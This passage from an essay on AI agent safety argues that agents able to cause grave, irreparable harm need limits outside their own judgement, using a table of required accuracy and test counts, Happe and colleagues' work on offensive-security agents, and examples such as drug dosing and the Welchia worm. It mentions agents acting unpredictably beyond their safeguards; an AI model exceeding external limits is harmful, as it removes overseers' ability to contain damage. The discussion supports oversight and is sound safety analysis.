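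An agent's impact can also change after its release. Someone may replace the AI model inside it with a more capable one, and safeguards that were good enough for the old model may not contain the new one. The agent's author would have had no part in that decision and might have been unable to foresee the result.

The argument is persuasive about a tool that anyone can download, but weaker about each use of it. An operator who runs the agent on a test network with no route to other systems has limited its impact, even though the agent's author could not. The customary law of war similarly judges a weapon separately from a particular attack.

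Happe and colleagues also do not claim that indeterminate impact is unacceptable by itself. A network scanner could do catastrophic damage in a power station, but few people can physically get into one, and the agreed rules of a test restrict what they may do there. These limits can make up for the scanner's uncertain impact. The new agents, they argue, combine uncertain impact with unpredictable behaviour and a much larger group of potential users, so such limits are no longer enough. They recommend human oversight outside closed test environments and controlled access to models with offensive abilities, but do not call for a ban.

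### The version that survives

A rule that an agent's effects must always be containable fails because it would prohibit urgent public warnings, and because accuracy can reasonably make up for missing recall when mistakes are affordable. The opposite view, that enough accuracy can always take the place of containment, fails when mistakes are very costly. In the worked example, suppose a limit or recall still keeps the loss from each mistake to 5, while the loss without it grows:

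| Loss from each uncontained mistake | Accuracy needed for an average value of 8.5 | Error-free tests needed to show this with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 98.3% | About 180 |
| 8,000 | 99.98% | About 16,000 |
| 800,000 | 99.9998% | About 1.6 million |

A developer could run 180 realistic tests in an afternoon. Running 1.6 million without an error would be much harder, and the result would still apply only to tasks like those tested. In principle, greater accuracy could still make up for weaker containability, but the operator can no longer show that the agent is accurate enough.

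The defensible claim is that an agent should not be able to cause grave and irreparable harm unless something other than its own judgement limits that harm. A higher test score does not remove this requirement if no practical test could show that the agent is accurate enough to do without the limit. The requirement also applies to an agent that follows its instructions exactly, because the person who gave them may be mistaken and the people harmed may never have agreed to the risk. How strict the limit should be can still depend on the agent's purpose.

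Under this version, the shop may announce the correct price of its kettle to a million customers, because vouchers and apologies can make up for most of the harm that might follow. The food agency may publish its warning, because delay could do worse and more lasting harm than a false alarm. An agent that sets drug doses in a hospital needs a maximum dose that it cannot change, however good its record is. A self-spreading repair program like Welchia would be unacceptable even if it had no known faults, because nothing outside the program could stop it from reaching the kind of life-critical hospital computer that worried Bontchev.

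People will disagree about which harms are grave, which are beyond repair and how many tests are practical, so deciding where the requirement applies still involves some weighing of advantages and disadvantages. The requirement would no longer apply if someone could prove that an agent would behave safely in every situation it might meet. Moon and Varshney's proof covers only the software around an agent, so for now it is a reason to trust well-built limits more than the agent's behaviour.
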